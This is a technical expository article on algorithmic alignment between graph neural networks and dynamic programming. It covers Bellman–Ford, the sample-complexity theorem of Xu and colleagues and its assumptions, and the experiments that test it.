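# Algorithmic alignment between message-passing networks and dynamic programming

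## Message passing, dynamic programming and the Bellman–Ford algorithm

A graph neural network (GNN) takes a graph as its input. It keeps a vector of numbers for each node and repeatedly updates that vector using the vectors of neighbouring nodes. Dynamic programming (DP) solves a large problem by combining stored answers to smaller ones. Both procedures hold a table of values and repeatedly recompute each entry from other entries. Xu, Li and colleagues (2019) built a theory on this resemblance in *What Can Neural Networks Reason About?* They introduced the term algorithmic alignment for the case where each learnable part of a network has only one easy step of an algorithm to learn, and they argued that an aligned network needs fewer training examples.

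The theory belongs to neural algorithmic reasoning, a field that tries to train networks to carry out classical algorithms, partly because those algorithms are reliable. Mohsenvand (2026), in *Attention at Absolute Zero*, gives the example of breadth-first search, which finds every town reachable from a starting town by repeating the same few steps, whether the map has ten towns or ten thousand. A network trained on small maps usually becomes less accurate as the maps grow.

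### Graphs, modules and layers

A graph consists of nodes and edges, and each edge joins a pair of nodes. On a road map, the nodes are towns and the edges are roads. An edge between nodes u and v may have a weight, w_uv, such as the length of the road. The neighbours of a node are the nodes that share an edge with it.

The trainable parts of a GNN are usually multilayer perceptrons (MLPs). An MLP takes a fixed-length list of numbers, multiplies it by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of constants, and applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry. It typically repeats these steps a few times, with new weights each time. A common nonlinear function is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others unchanged. Training adjusts the weights and constants. A module is a part of a network, usually a small MLP, that is trained to fit one function.

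One layer of a message-passing GNN updates all the node vectors at once. Writing h_v for the vector of node v, the rule is

`h_v(new) = update( h_v , aggregate over neighbours u of message(h_u, w_uv) )`

For each neighbour u of a node v, the message module takes u's current vector and the weight of the connecting edge, and outputs a new vector, the message. The aggregation merges all the messages into one vector, which the update module then combines with v's old vector. In the survey *Theory of Graph Neural Networks* (Jegelka, 2022), the message may also depend on the receiving node's vector. If the task needs one answer about the whole graph, a final readout step combines the vectors of all the nodes.

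Every node uses the same modules, so a trained layer can run on a graph of any size. Information travels one edge per layer, so after three layers a node's vector can depend only on nodes up to three edges away. Some designs give up this locality by connecting every node to every other, as Xu and colleagues did.

A node's neighbours have no natural order, so the aggregation must give the same result whatever order they are taken in. Sum, maximum and minimum all meet this requirement, and they apply to vectors entry by entry. If three neighbours contribute the numbers 2, 5 and 5, the sum is 12, the maximum is 5 and the minimum is 2. Removing one of the 5s lowers the sum to 7 but leaves the maximum and minimum unchanged. A sum therefore grows with the number of neighbours, while a maximum or minimum depends only on one extreme value. Either of these two can be computed from the other by negating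 the numbers and then negating the result.

### Dynamic programming and shortest paths

Xu and colleagues write the dynamic programs they have in mind in one general form:

`Answer[k][i] = Update( Answer[k−1][j], j = 1..n )`

The index k counts rounds, each one pass of the algorithm's update rule, and i runs over the n subproblems. The program keeps a row of n answers and computes each new row from the previous one. Update depends on the task and may ignore most of the entries it receives.

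The shortest-path problem, which is to find the length of the shortest path from a chosen source to every node, fits this form. Nerem, Chen and colleagues (2025) note in *Graph neural networks extrapolate out-of-distribution for shortest paths* that the problem is decomposable because a shortest path from s to t that runs through u consists of a shortest path from s to u followed by a shortest path from u to t. So a node can use its neighbours' distances without knowing the routes that produced them.

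The Bellman–Ford algorithm uses this property directly. It starts with distance 0 at the source and infinity everywhere else. In each round it replaces every node's distance d_v by

`d_v(new) = min( d_v , minimum over neighbours u of (d_u + w_uv) )`

In *Neural Execution of Graph Algorithms*, Veličković, Ying and colleagues (2019) trained networks to imitate this version. In the general form above, `Answer[k][v]` is the distance of v after k rounds.

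An example graph has four nodes, s (the source), a, b and t, and five undirected edges: s–a of weight 4, s–b of weight 1, b–a of weight 2, a–t of weight 1 and b–t of weight 5.

| Round | s | a | b | t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ |
| 1 | 0 | 4 | 1 | ∞ |
| 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

In round 1, only the neighbours of s get a finite distance, 4 for a and 1 for b. In round 2, a's distance falls to 3, because the path through b has length 1 + 2 = 3. Node t gets its first finite distance in the same round, the smaller of 4 + 1 = 5 through a and 1 + 5 = 6 through b. This calculation still uses a's distance from round 1. Round 3 uses the updated distance of 3, so t's distance falls from 5 to 4, the length of the path s–b–a–t. A fourth round would change no distances.

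After k rounds, each entry is the length of the shortest path that uses at most k edges, or infinity if there is none. This is because a path to v with at most k edges arrives by an edge from some neighbour u, and the part before that edge has at most k − 1 edges, so the previous row already contains the best length for it. On a graph with n nodes and no negative weights, a shortest path never has to visit a node twice, so n − 1 rounds are always enough, and the example needs all three.

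Textbook code often goes through the edges one at a time instead, overwriting distances as it goes, so an edge late in the list can use changes made earlier in the same sweep. On the example, one such sweep in the edge order given above finds all the final distances: a gets 4, b gets 1, a drops to 3, and t gets 4. A message-passing layer cannot do this, because it computes all the new vectors from the old ones. It corresponds to the version with simultaneous updates, and in what follows a round of Bellman–Ford always means a round of that version.

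### The match, term by term

Each part of the layer's formula corresponds to a part of the round's formula. The last column of the table shows round 2 for node a.

| Message-passing layer | Bellman–Ford round | Node a in round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| neighbour's vector h_u | neighbour's distance d_u | s: 0, b: 1, t: ∞ |
| message(h_u, w_uv) | d_u + w_uv | 0 + 4 = 4, 1 + 2 = 3, ∞ |
| aggregation | minimum over neighbours | 3 |
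| update with the old h_v | smaller of old distance and minimum | min(4, 3) = 3 |

The Gradient's *Neural algorithmic reasoning*, an essay for a general audience, draws the same correspondence. The modules only have to supply an addition in the message and a comparison in the update. Nerem and colleagues remove the comparison by giving every node an edge to itself of weight zero. The old distance then enters the minimum as one more candidate, d_v + 0, so the update only has to pass the result on.

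They also show that a very small GNN can run the algorithm. Their simplest one has one number per node and five parameters. Three are weights, which multiply the neighbour's distance, the edge weight and the aggregated minimum, and two are added constants. With the weights set to 1 and the constants set to 0, the layer performs one Bellman–Ford round exactly. The ReLUs don't change the result because distances are never negative here. Infinity must be replaced by a finite number, and any number larger than the sum of all the edge weights works. In the example the edge weights add up to 13, so 14 would be enough.

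Other aggregations match the algorithm less closely. A network that takes the maximum must negate the messages and restore the sign in the update, which is easy for an MLP. With a sum, node a would receive 4 + 3 = 7 from s and b, which is not the distance of any node. Xu and colleagues, who define their GNN with a sum, note that smooth approximations can recover a maximum or minimum. One of them exponentiates the negated candidates, adds them up, and takes minus the logarithm of the total. For 4 and 3 this gives about 2.69 instead of 3. Multiplying the candidates by 10 beforehand and dividing the result by 10 afterwards brings it to within 0.00001 of 3. The modules must then learn exponentials and logarithms as well as addition.

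An MLP that received the whole graph as one long list of numbers would have a much harder task. It would have to learn every addition and minimum in each round separately, because nothing in its structure reflects that they are all the same operation.

### What it means to need few examples

To compare how hard two functions are to learn, Xu and colleagues use probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, a framework that Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. Let g be the function to learn, for instance the map from a weighted graph with a marked source to the distance of t. Let D be the probability distribution that generates the inputs. A learning algorithm A, meaning a network together with its training method, receives M independent examples from D with their correct answers and returns a function f. Fix an error level ε and a failure probability δ. Then A learns g from M examples if

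`P( |f(x) − g(x)| < ε ) ≥ 1 − δ , for x drawn from D`

The sample complexity of g for A is the smallest M for which this holds. For example, with ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, the predicted distance must be within 0.5 of the true distance on at least 95% of new graphs.

In this definition the probability is only over the new input x. Standard PAC definitions also include a failure probability for an unlucky draw of training examples, which can mislead any learner. Xu and colleagues leave the randomness of the training draw implicit.

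Sample complexity depends on the learner as much as on the function, so a GNN may need few samples to learn a function that an MLP needs many to learn. Alignment is meant to explain this difference. Sample complexity also depends on D, the distribution from which both training and test inputs are drawn. A low sample complexity on graphs of 20 nodes therefore doesn't imply good performance on graphs of 100, which is an important limitation when the function is an algorithm. Wittig, Vasileiou and colleagues (2026) raise this objection to most existing analyses in *Which Algorithms Can Graph Neural Networks Learn?*, arguing that they offer little insight into larger or differently structured graphs.

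### Networks trained to execute algorithms

Researchers often study this match by training networks to imitate an algorithm round by round. In the design that Veličković and colleagues used in 2019, an encoder turns each node's current state, such as its distance, into a vector. A GNN, called the processor, updates the vectors by message passing. A decoder then converts the updated vectors into each node's new distance and its predecessor, the neighbour through which its best path arrives. The decoded values can serve as the next input, and the processor runs again with the same weights until a small extra network signals the end. The training targets include the algorithm's recorded intermediate states, called hints, as well as the final answer. For the four-node graph, the network would have to output 5 for t after the second round and 4 after the third.

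Such networks are commonly tested on CLRS-30, a benchmark of 30 algorithms from the textbook *Introduction to Algorithms* by Cormen, Leiserson, Rivest and Stein (hence CLRS). *The CLRS Algorithmic Reasoning Benchmark* (Veličković, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues, 2022) introduced it. The algorithms range from sorting and searching to geometry and string matching, and the benchmark represents them all as computations on graphs. In sorting, for example, each item becomes a node. Networks train on inputs of 16 nodes and are tested on inputs of 64. The benchmark does not grade numerical outputs, so for Bellman–Ford the graded answer is the set of predecessors (s for b, b for a, a for t), and the distances appear only among the hints. The best network in the 2022 paper averaged about 50% on the larger inputs. *FloydNet* (Yu, Zeng and Ye, 2026) had reached 96.64% by January 2026, and in November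 Mohsenvand reached 97.04% without any hints. Both networks keep a vector for every pair of nodes, whereas a message-passing GNN keeps one for every node, so their scores are not evidence about the match in the table above.

### Three questions about the match

Simple arithmetic shows that a message-passing layer can perform a round of Bellman–Ford. How this affects training is harder to determine. One question is whether the match reduces the number of training examples needed, and if so, by how much and under what assumptions. Another is whether it determines which algorithm the network learns. A network that correctly outputs 4 for t may never have computed the 5 that Bellman–Ford holds one round earlier, and a test of final answers alone would not detect this. A third question is whether layers correspond to rounds, so that the second layer of a three-layer network does what the algorithm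 does in its second round, or whether the network can divide the work in some other way.

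## What algorithmic alignment means and what its theorem proves

The argument that a GNN needs fewer examples starts from a puzzle. Xu and colleagues compared GNNs with plain MLPs, which receive all the objects as one long list, and with Deep Sets. A Deep Set applies the same MLP to each object separately, adds up the results and feeds the total to another MLP:

`y = MLP2( sum over objects s of MLP1(X_s) )`

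Here X_s is the vector describing object s. Unlike a GNN, a Deep Set does not combine any two objects before taking the sum.

In principle, all three designs can compute the functions at issue. A GNN can approximate any continuous function of a set to any desired accuracy, provided that the order of the objects doesn't matter, their number has an upper limit and their vectors lie in a closed, bounded region. Earlier work had established this for Deep Sets, and a GNN layer becomes a Deep Set when its message module uses only one of the two objects it receives. An MLP can represent every function that a GNN can. Xu and colleagues show this by constructing an MLP that contains a separate copy of the GNN's message module for every pair of objects in each GNN layer. For sets of varying size, they build one such MLP per size and add a part that selects the right one.

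Yet the designs perform very differently on new inputs, and Deep Sets fail on tasks that GNNs learn well. All the models had been tuned to fit their training sets perfectly, which rules out a lack of expressive power or a failure to fit the data. The gap must come from generalisation, that is, from which of the many functions that fit the training data each network learns.

### The definition

Let g be the function to learn and let N be a network with n modules, N_1 to N_n. The functions f_1, …, f_n generate g for N if the network computes g once f_i takes the place of N_i for every i. The network (M, ε, δ)-algorithmically aligns with g if it meets two conditions:

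1. The functions f_1, …, f_n generate g for N.
2. Each module N_i has a learning algorithm A_i such that `n · max_i C_{A_i}(f_i, ε, δ) ≤ M`.

C is the sample complexity at error level ε and failure probability δ. Suppose a GNN has three layers, each with its own message module, and a readout module. If each message module needs 500 examples and the readout needs 200, then n is 4, the largest sample complexity is 500, and the network aligns with M = 4 × 500 = 2,000. M is a number of examples, so a small M means good alignment.

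Alignment is therefore a matter of degree. A plain MLP has a single module that must learn all of g, so M is the number of samples needed to learn g as a whole. The definition becomes useful when a network's structure splits g into pieces that take far fewer samples to learn.

Condition 2 makes alignment different from expressive power. Expressive power concerns only whether suitable weights exist, while condition 2 also limits how many samples are needed to learn them. Suppose a function g(x, y) is zero exactly when x = y, as the distance between two objects is. No function f satisfies g(x, y) = f(x) + f(y) for all x and y, because setting y = x gives 2f(x) = 0 for every x, which would make g zero everywhere. A Deep Set can still represent a comparison of all pairs, but one of its two MLPs has to learn all the comparing, which takes many samples.

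Alignment is also more specific than an inductive bias, which is a learner's tendency to prefer some functions over others that fit the data equally well. Battaglia and colleagues argued in 2018 that GNNs have a useful bias towards relations between objects, but they did not formalise it. Later authors often use the term "alignment" in a similarly loose way. Nerem and colleagues describe it as a conceptual framework for choosing architectures that can readily capture classical algorithms. Numeroso (2024), in *Reasoning Algorithmically in Graph Neural Networks*, introduces it as a capacity to learn and extrapolate on reasoning tasks, although the formal definition does not cover extrapolation.

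Numeroso also replaces n times the largest sample complexity with the sum of the modules' sample complexities, which must be at most M. In the example, the sum is 1,700. The sum cannot exceed n times the largest, so every network that aligns in the original sense also aligns in the revised one. The two formulas differ most when one module needs far more examples than the others. If one needs 10,000 and nine need 100 each, the original formula gives 100,000 and the sum gives 10,900. Xu and colleagues themselves describe summing the complexities when they explain how to calculate M.

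Separate modules for each layer make M larger than it needs to be. Every round of Bellman–Ford applies the same rule, so the separate modules must all learn the same function. Numeroso therefore prefers networks that reuse one set of weights in every layer. In the example, this leaves one message module and the readout, and M falls to 1,000.

### What makes a module cheap to train

Condition 2 requires the sample complexity of each module, which is hard to obtain for neural networks in general. Xu and colleagues use a result by Arora and colleagues (2019) about two-layer MLPs with far more weights than training examples. When gradient descent trains a sufficiently wide network, Jegelka explains, the network behaves approximately like kernel regression, a classical method with known error bounds. The result covers functions of the form

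`g(x) = sum over j of α_j (β_j · x)^(p_j)`

Each term takes a weighted sum of the inputs, with weights β_j, raises it to the power p_j, and multiplies it by a coefficient α_j. The power must be 1 or an even number. Up to a constant factor, the number of examples needed is at most

`( sum over j of p_j |α_j| ‖β_j‖^(p_j) + log(1/δ) ) / ε²`

where ‖β_j‖ is the Euclidean length of β_j. Theorem 3.5 in the paper extends this to outputs with m entries. The proof treats each entry as a separate function, to be learned with error ε/m and failure probability δ/m, so that the totals over all entries stay within ε and δ.

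The sum over j measures how hard the function is. The table gives its value for some functions a module might have to learn.

| Function | Value of the sum |
|---|---|
| d_u + w_uv, the Bellman–Ford message | √2 ≈ 1.4 |
| (x − y)² | 4 |
| (x_1 + … + x_10)² | 20 |
| (x_1 + … + x_10)⁴ | 400 |

The last two rows show why a loop inside a module makes the module harder to learn. A loop repeats an operation over many objects, so the module must learn a function of all of them at once. More objects mean either more terms in the sum or longer vectors β_j, and a high power magnifies the effect of length.

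### One pair against all pairs

Corollary 3.7 applies this to the sum of squared differences over all pairs of ℓ objects:

`g(S) = sum over i, j of (X_i − X_j)²`

A one-layer GNN only has to learn (x − y)² in its message module, since the aggregation and readout do the adding. For this function, β is (1, −1), with squared length 2, and p is 2, which gives the value 4 in the table. An MLP that receives all the objects at once must learn each of the ℓ² terms separately, so its value is about 4ℓ². For 10 objects this is 400, or 360 without the ten i = j terms, which are always zero. Xu and colleagues conclude that the MLP's bound is of order ℓ² times larger than the GNN's, which is of order 100 times larger for 10 objects. The actual ratio also depends on δ. At δ = 0.05, log(1/δ) adds about 3 to each value, making them about 363 and 7.

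The comparison's weak point is how errors add up. If the message module is off by up to ε on each pair, the sum over 100 pairs can be off by 100ε. To keep the total within ε in the worst case, the module would need an error of ε/100 per pair. Because the bound contains 1/ε², this multiplies the number of examples by 10,000, which more than cancels the GNN's advantage. The proof leaves this problem out on the ground that an MLP learning g incurs the same aggregation error. But Theorem 3.5 bounds the MLP's error on g as a whole, and the proof gives no reason why errors should accumulate there too.

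The GNN may do better than this worst case. Errors on different pairs can partly cancel, and if individual pairs are labeled, a set of 10 objects supplies 45 distinct pairs to train on, although they are not independent. The proof uses neither fact. The factor of ℓ² compares learning one step with learning the whole function at the same nominal error, not two networks at equal final accuracy.

### The theorem and its proof

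Theorem 3.6 links the cost of the modules to the cost of the whole network. Suppose that N (M, ε, δ)-aligns with g and that the input sets have a bounded number of objects. Then N can learn g from M examples with error O(ε) and failure probability O(δ), meaning at most a constant times ε and δ, under three assumptions:

- Sequential learning: the modules train one after another. Each receives the outputs of the trained modules before it, but its labels come from the correct functions.
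- Algorithm stability: if the training inputs shift slightly, the learned function changes by at most L0 times the largest shift.
- Lipschitzness: if the input of a learned function moves by some distance, its output moves by at most L1 times that distance.

On the four-node example graph, Bellman–Ford gives node a the distance 4 after one round and 3 after two. If the trained first layer outputs 4.1 instead of 4, the second layer trains with 4.1 among its inputs, but its label for a is still exactly 3.

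The proof goes through the modules in order and bounds the error at each one. For a given module, let f be the correct function and f̂ the learned one. Let z be the input the module would receive if all earlier modules were perfect, and ẑ the input it actually receives.

1. The first module receives correct inputs, so by the definition of alignment its error is below ε with probability at least 1 − δ. The aggregation combines a bounded number of its outputs, so the input to the next module is off by at most a constant times ε.
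2. Suppose the input of a later module is off by at most e, so that ‖ẑ − z‖ ≤ e. By the triangle inequality, `‖f̂(ẑ) − f(z)‖ ≤ ‖f̂(ẑ) − f̂(z)‖ + ‖f̂(z) − f(z)‖`. Lipschitzness limits ‖f̂(ẑ) − f̂(z)‖ to L1 · e.
3. To bound ‖f̂(z) − f(z)‖, let f̃ be the function that the same training method would have produced from correct inputs. Alignment guarantees that f̃ is within ε of f, and stability keeps f̂ within L0 · e of f̃.
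4. The module's output is therefore off by at most (L0 + L1) · e + ε. Since e was a constant times ε, this is again a constant times ε, and the argument repeats until the last module.

The constant can be very large. Take L0 = L1 = 1, ε = 0.001 and an aggregation that sums 10 messages. The bound on the error is 0.001 after the first module, then 0.021, 0.421 and 8.421. If the aggregation is a minimum instead, the errors don't accumulate across messages, because a minimum of numbers that are each off by at most e is also off by at most e. The bounds are then 0.001, 0.003, 0.007 and 0.015, which still roughly double with each module.

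Jegelka notes that the O notation hides the Lipschitz constants, the number of modules and the graph size, and restates the theorem for a constant number of modules. This restriction matters for shortest paths, because a graph with n nodes may require n − 1 rounds. If every round has its own layer and module, larger graphs need more modules, and the hidden constant can grow exponentially. The theorem is therefore informative for graphs up to some fixed size, but it doesn't establish how the number of examples needed grows with graph size.

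### How realistic the assumptions are

Xu and colleagues assume stability without deriving it for any particular training method. The proof also needs the inputs to be nearly correct for all M training examples, whereas the PAC guarantee allows larger errors on a fraction δ of inputs, which could be 50 out of 1,000 examples when δ = 0.05. This step is valid if every module fits its own training examples closely, as MLPs with many more weights than examples usually do, but the proof does not state this condition.

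Every MLP with ReLUs is Lipschitz for some constant L1, so the question is how large L1 is. Wittig and colleagues bound L1 by multiplying together the largest factors by which each of the MLP's weight matrices can stretch a vector, and they call this bound a certificate. If three matrices can each at most double a vector's length, the certificate is 8. Ordinary training does nothing to keep the certificate small, so they add a penalty to the training loss whenever it exceeds the value known to suffice for the target algorithm.

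Like any PAC guarantee, the theorem covers only test inputs from the training distribution.

Sequential learning is the assumption furthest from normal practice. Researchers usually train all the modules together, end to end, with labels only for the final answer. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the auxiliary labels are not available in practice, but report that the same pattern appears in their end-to-end experiments. They leave the theory of end-to-end training to future work.

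Training with hints comes closer to what the theorem assumes, but all the modules usually still train together. Hints also record each node's state after a round, while the theorem requires a label for the output of every module. For a GNN that sums its messages, those labels would be something like the exponentials that approximate a minimum, rather than distances.

*Efficiently Learning Branching Networks for Multitask Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) measured how many examples a GNN needed, with and without labels for the intermediate steps, before its validation error on the final step fell below 1%. It tested breadth-first search, Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm and Prim's algorithm, which finds the cheapest set of edges that connects all the nodes. The labels roughly halved the number of examples needed for Dijkstra and Prim, but the GNN could reach the same error without them. Because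 both training methods used a GNN, the comparison doesn't show whether an MLP would need more examples.

### Attempts to do without the labels

For simpler functions, Du and colleagues proved a bound for end-to-end training of infinitely wide GNNs in 2019, which Jegelka also describes. It applies only to whole-graph labels. The function to learn must first add up the vectors of each node and its neighbours, with a scaling factor, then apply a function of the same kind as in Theorem 3.5, and finally sum over all the nodes. The bound on the number of examples grows with the square of the number of nodes. The result covers a single round of linear aggregation, but not a minimum over neighbours or a long sequence of rounds. Xu and colleagues say their own theorem covers a broader class of functions but makes stronger simplifying assumptions.

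Wittig and colleagues avoid intermediate labels in another way. They prove that a network approximates the target algorithm on every input in its domain if its loss on a suitable training set is small enough. The loss combines the error on final outputs with the penalty on the certificate, and the training set must contain an example close to every possible input. The proof applies the triangle inequality once, to the whole network. The network's answer on a new input is close to its answer on the nearest training example, which is close to the correct answer for that example, which is close to the correct answer on the new input.

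This removes the sequential training, but it is not a PAC result. The examples are chosen to cover the input space rather than drawn at random, so the training set's size is not a sample complexity in the sense used above. Wittig and colleagues also do not guarantee that gradient descent will reach the small loss the theorem requires.

In *Learning to Execute Graph Algorithms Exactly with Graph Neural Networks*, Fetrat Qharabagh, Back de Luca and colleagues (2026) accept the labels but seek a stronger guarantee. They train MLPs on single instructions, each consisting of a pattern of bits and the correct output. The training data contains no graphs. To run an algorithm, they average the predictions of many such MLPs, round every output to 0 or 1, and then pass messages between the nodes. The rounding removes small errors before they reach the next layer, so they don't grow from one module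 to the next as they can in Theorem 3.6.

For Bellman–Ford with b-bit numbers and at most D neighbours per node, a training set of order b · D² is provably enough for a GNN to execute the algorithm exactly with arbitrarily high probability. With 8 bits and three neighbours, b · D² is 72, and the graph may have up to 255 nodes. In an earlier feedforward design that takes the whole graph as one input vector, the number of instructions grows at least linearly with the number of nodes. For the GNN it grows only logarithmically because all the nodes share the same modules, which is the advantage that alignment is meant to capture.

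The theorem is about infinitely wide MLPs, and even small settings can require averaging thousands of MLPs. Fetrat Qharabagh and colleagues could therefore run the trained networks only on message flooding, a much simpler algorithm that spreads a message through a graph. One Bellman–Ford round also takes many message-passing steps, since the network does the arithmetic one bit at a time. Because each instruction comes with its correct output, the result leaves the end-to-end case open.

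### Comparing two upper bounds

Theorem 3.5 gives an upper bound, a number of examples that is enough for learning. So even if all its assumptions hold, the theory does not prove that an MLP needs more examples than a GNN. If 400 examples are enough for the MLP and 4 are enough for the GNN, the MLP might still learn from 3. Proving that the GNN has the advantage would require a lower bound for the MLP, showing that it fails with fewer than some number of examples.

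Xu and colleagues accordingly state the corollary in terms of bounds, and Jegelka likewise describes the result as a gap in upper bounds that supports the empirical findings. The title of Theorem 3.6, that alignment improves sample complexity, is stronger than what the theorem implies. The instruction counts of Fetrat Qharabagh and colleagues have a similar limitation, since they compare two particular constructions and do not rule out a feedforward one that uses fewer instructions.

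### The minimum is not a polynomial

Bellman–Ford is the standard example of alignment, but Theorem 3.5 does not directly cover its central operation. The minimum of two numbers is

`min(a, b) = (a + b − |a − b|) / 2`

and the absolute value has a sharp corner at zero, which no finite sum of powers can reproduce. A polynomial can only approximate it. Between −1 and 1, for instance, x² + 1/8 stays within 1/8 of |x|. Halving the error takes a polynomial of roughly twice the degree, and high powers are expensive. For (a − b)^p, the value of the sum in Theorem 3.5 is 4 when p = 2, 128 when p = 8 and 4,096 when p = 16, before multiplying by the coefficient.

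Numeroso points out that a network that takes the minimum in its aggregation avoids the problem, because it only has to learn the sum d_u + w_uv, which needs the fewest examples of any function in the table. But the GNNs in the experiments of Xu and colleagues sum their messages, so their modules did have to learn the nonlinear part. The definition of alignment allows for this, since it accepts sample-complexity bounds from any source, but the paper gives no such bound for these modules. It works out a numerical comparison only for the sum of squared differences and never calculates M for Bellman–Ford. Its claim that GNNs learn shortest paths from few examples rests on the general argument and on experiments.

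### Finding a good alignment

The definition does not specify which functions f_1, …, f_n to choose, and no general method finds the choice with the smallest M. Xu and colleagues compare the problem to Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output, which no algorithm can compute in general. They add that the best alignment is rarely necessary. Any alignment gives a valid upper bound, so one with an acceptably small M is enough to predict that a network will learn a task.

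This reply works for predictions of success but not for predictions of failure. To show that a network aligns badly with a function, one has to rule out every possible choice of f_1, …, f_n, not just the obvious one. The function in Corollary 3.7 is a good example. It looks like a comparison of pairs, which Deep Sets should find difficult, but expanding the squares gives

`sum over i, j of (X_i − X_j)² = 2ℓ · (sum of X_i²) − 2 · (sum of X_i)²`

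For the numbers 1, 2 and 4, both sides equal 28. A Deep Set can compute the right-hand side without comparing any objects. Its first MLP outputs X_i and X_i² for each object, and its second combines the sums of these outputs over all objects. For 10 objects, the table's measure is 24 for the second MLP's function, against 360 for an MLP that has to learn the whole function.

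## Experiments on whether aligned networks need fewer examples

The theory compares only upper bounds, so the claim that GNNs need fewer examples than MLPs depends on experiments. Xu and colleagues tested it on four artificial tasks, ordered by the complexity of the algorithm each requires. The input is always a set of objects, which the GNNs treat as the nodes of a fully connected graph.

| Task | Input | Training examples | Test accuracy |
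|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum value difference | 25 treasures | 50,000 | MLP 9%, Deep Sets 96%, MLP on sorted input 100% |
| Furthest pair | 25 treasures | 60,000 | Deep Sets 21%, GNNs above 90% |
| Monster trainer | a trainer and 10 monsters | 200,000 | four-layer GNN 94% |
| Subset sum | 6 numbers | 40,000 | exhaustive-search network 98%, GNNs much lower |

### The four tasks

In the first task, each treasure has a location, a colour and a value from 0 to 100, and the network must output the difference between the highest and lowest values. A Deep Set suits this task because it can approximate a maximum and a minimum by summing over individual objects. The MLP learned almost nothing, since its 9% accuracy is about what it would get by always answering 97, the most common difference between the highest and lowest of 25 random values.

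The second task asks for the colours of the two treasures furthest apart. Locations have eight coordinates, and the distance is the sum of the absolute differences along each. A single GNN layer can compare all the pairs, while a Deep Set processes each object separately before summing. Always guessing the same two colours would score less than 6%, so the Deep Set's 21% shows that it learned something, perhaps that treasures near a corner are more likely to belong to the furthest pair.

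Xu and colleagues predicted this failure from the fact that a distance cannot be written as f(x) + f(y). That argument is incomplete, because a Deep Set can find the largest distance without comparing pairs. For each pattern of plus and minus signs, it can add up every treasure's signed coordinates and subtract the lowest total from the highest. The largest difference across all the patterns is the largest distance. With eight coordinates, this takes 128 patterns, fewer than the 300 pairs that 25 treasures form. The result therefore shows that training on 60,000 examples did not find a good solution, but the theory had not ruled one out.

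The third task, the monster trainer game, is a shortest-path problem. Ten monsters with levels 1 to 10 stand on a grid, and a trainer at level 0 must defeat a particular one. The trainer may challenge any monster of a higher level, and then moves to its position and rises to its level. Each challenge costs the distance travelled times the difference in level. Walking 10 squares to a level-4 monster costs 40, but stopping halfway to defeat a level-2 monster reduces the total to 5 × 2 + 5 × 2 = 20. The network must learn the cost rule from examples and predict the lowest possible cost, out of 200 classes. Xu and colleagues excluded easy games by keeping only those with shortest paths of length 3 to 7, in equal proportions. Only GNNs with at least four layers did well, and seven layers added just one point.

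The last task, subset sum, is to decide whether some of six given numbers add up to zero. The answer is yes for half the training examples. Xu and colleagues expected GNNs to fail because, they argued, dynamic programming cannot solve the problem, and the GNNs did fail. A network built to match exhaustive search reached 98% accuracy. It runs the same small network on each of the 63 non-empty subsets and takes the maximum of the results, so its modules only have to learn to recognise a sum of zero. This supports the idea that a matching structure helps, but the designers had already supplied most of the algorithm. For 30 numbers, the same design would have to process more than a billion subsets.

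### From test accuracy to sample complexity

Because every model fitted its training set perfectly, test accuracy at one training-set size shows which network learned more from the same examples, though it doesn't give either network's sample complexity. If one network reaches 96% from 50,000 examples and another reaches 9%, the second needs more than 50,000 to match it. To get a perfect fit on the treasure tasks, Xu and colleagues tried MLPs and Deep Sets with up to 5,000 units per hidden layer and up to 16 hidden layers, while the GNNs' modules had at most 256 units and four hidden layers.

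It is unclear how many more examples the less aligned network needs. For the monster game, Xu and colleagues also trained on smaller samples of the data and tested every model on the same games. When the training set grew from 40,000 to 80,000 examples, the four-layer GNN's accuracy rose by 23 percentage points and the Deep Set's by 0.2, so the GNN made better use of additional data in this range. But sample complexity is the number of examples needed to reach a fixed target, say 90% accuracy, and the Deep Set misses that target even with all 200,000 examples. Its sample complexity is therefore above 200,000, but these results don't provide an estimate.

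The experiments also do not test the theory's one numerical prediction, that the MLP's disadvantage should grow with the square of the number of objects (Corollary 3.7). Testing this would require learning curves for sets of several sizes, but each of the four tasks uses a single size. The outputs are also classes, while Theorem 3.5 bounds the error of a numerical output.

### Sorting the input

The clearest support for the theory comes from a variation on the first task, in which Xu and colleagues sorted the treasures by value before giving them to the MLP. Its accuracy rose from 9% to 100%. In a sorted list the answer is the last value minus the first, so the MLP can ignore the other 23 treasures. With unsorted input, it has to find the largest and smallest values itself. By the measure in Theorem 3.5, subtracting the first value from the last scores √2, or about 1.4, the same as the Bellman–Ford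 message.

This comparison changes only the function to be learned, which becomes simpler, while the type of network, the number of examples and the correct answers stay the same. In most of the other comparisons, the networks differ in several ways at once. The result is therefore direct evidence for the second condition in the definition of alignment, that each module's function should be learnable from few examples.

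Sorting also makes the output independent of the order in which the treasures were originally listed. Sorting by a location coordinate would do the same without revealing the highest and lowest values. If an MLP trained on that input still failed, the simpler function would have to be the reason that sorting by value helps.

A later experiment found a similar effect in transformers, networks in which every item can receive information from every other item in each layer through learned weights called attention. In *Lost in Tokenization* (2026), a one-layer transformer correctly decided whether a graph was connected at every graph size tested when its input came from the graph's Laplacian, a matrix built from the edges and the number of neighbours of each node. When the input was the adjacency matrix, which lists only the edges, accuracy fell to chance for graphs of 128 nodes or more. The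 number of zero eigenvalues of the Laplacian equals the number of separate pieces of the graph, so computing the eigenvalues beforehand solves most of the problem, much as sorting does for the MLP.

### Symmetry, parameter sharing and aggregation

GNNs and Deep Sets give the same answer whatever the order of the objects, while a plain MLP has to learn this symmetry from examples. The MLP's 9% on the first task may therefore be due to its lack of symmetry rather than to poor alignment. Symmetry cannot explain the gap between Deep Sets and GNNs on the second task, because both have it and Deep Sets score far lower.

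Shuffling the objects each time the MLP sees an example could separate the two explanations. Studies of geometric symmetries suggest that such augmentation can help a lot. In *Does equivariance matter at scale?* (2024), a transformer with built-in symmetry needed less data than an ordinary one, but the ordinary one matched its data efficiency when trained on transformed copies for thousands of epochs (passes through the training set). *Equivariance by Local Canonicalization* (2025) compared the two approaches on molecules. Error fell faster with more data when the symmetry was built in, but augmentation sometimes gave lower error on small training sets. Neither result transfers directly to sets of 25 objects, which have about 10²⁵ possible orders.

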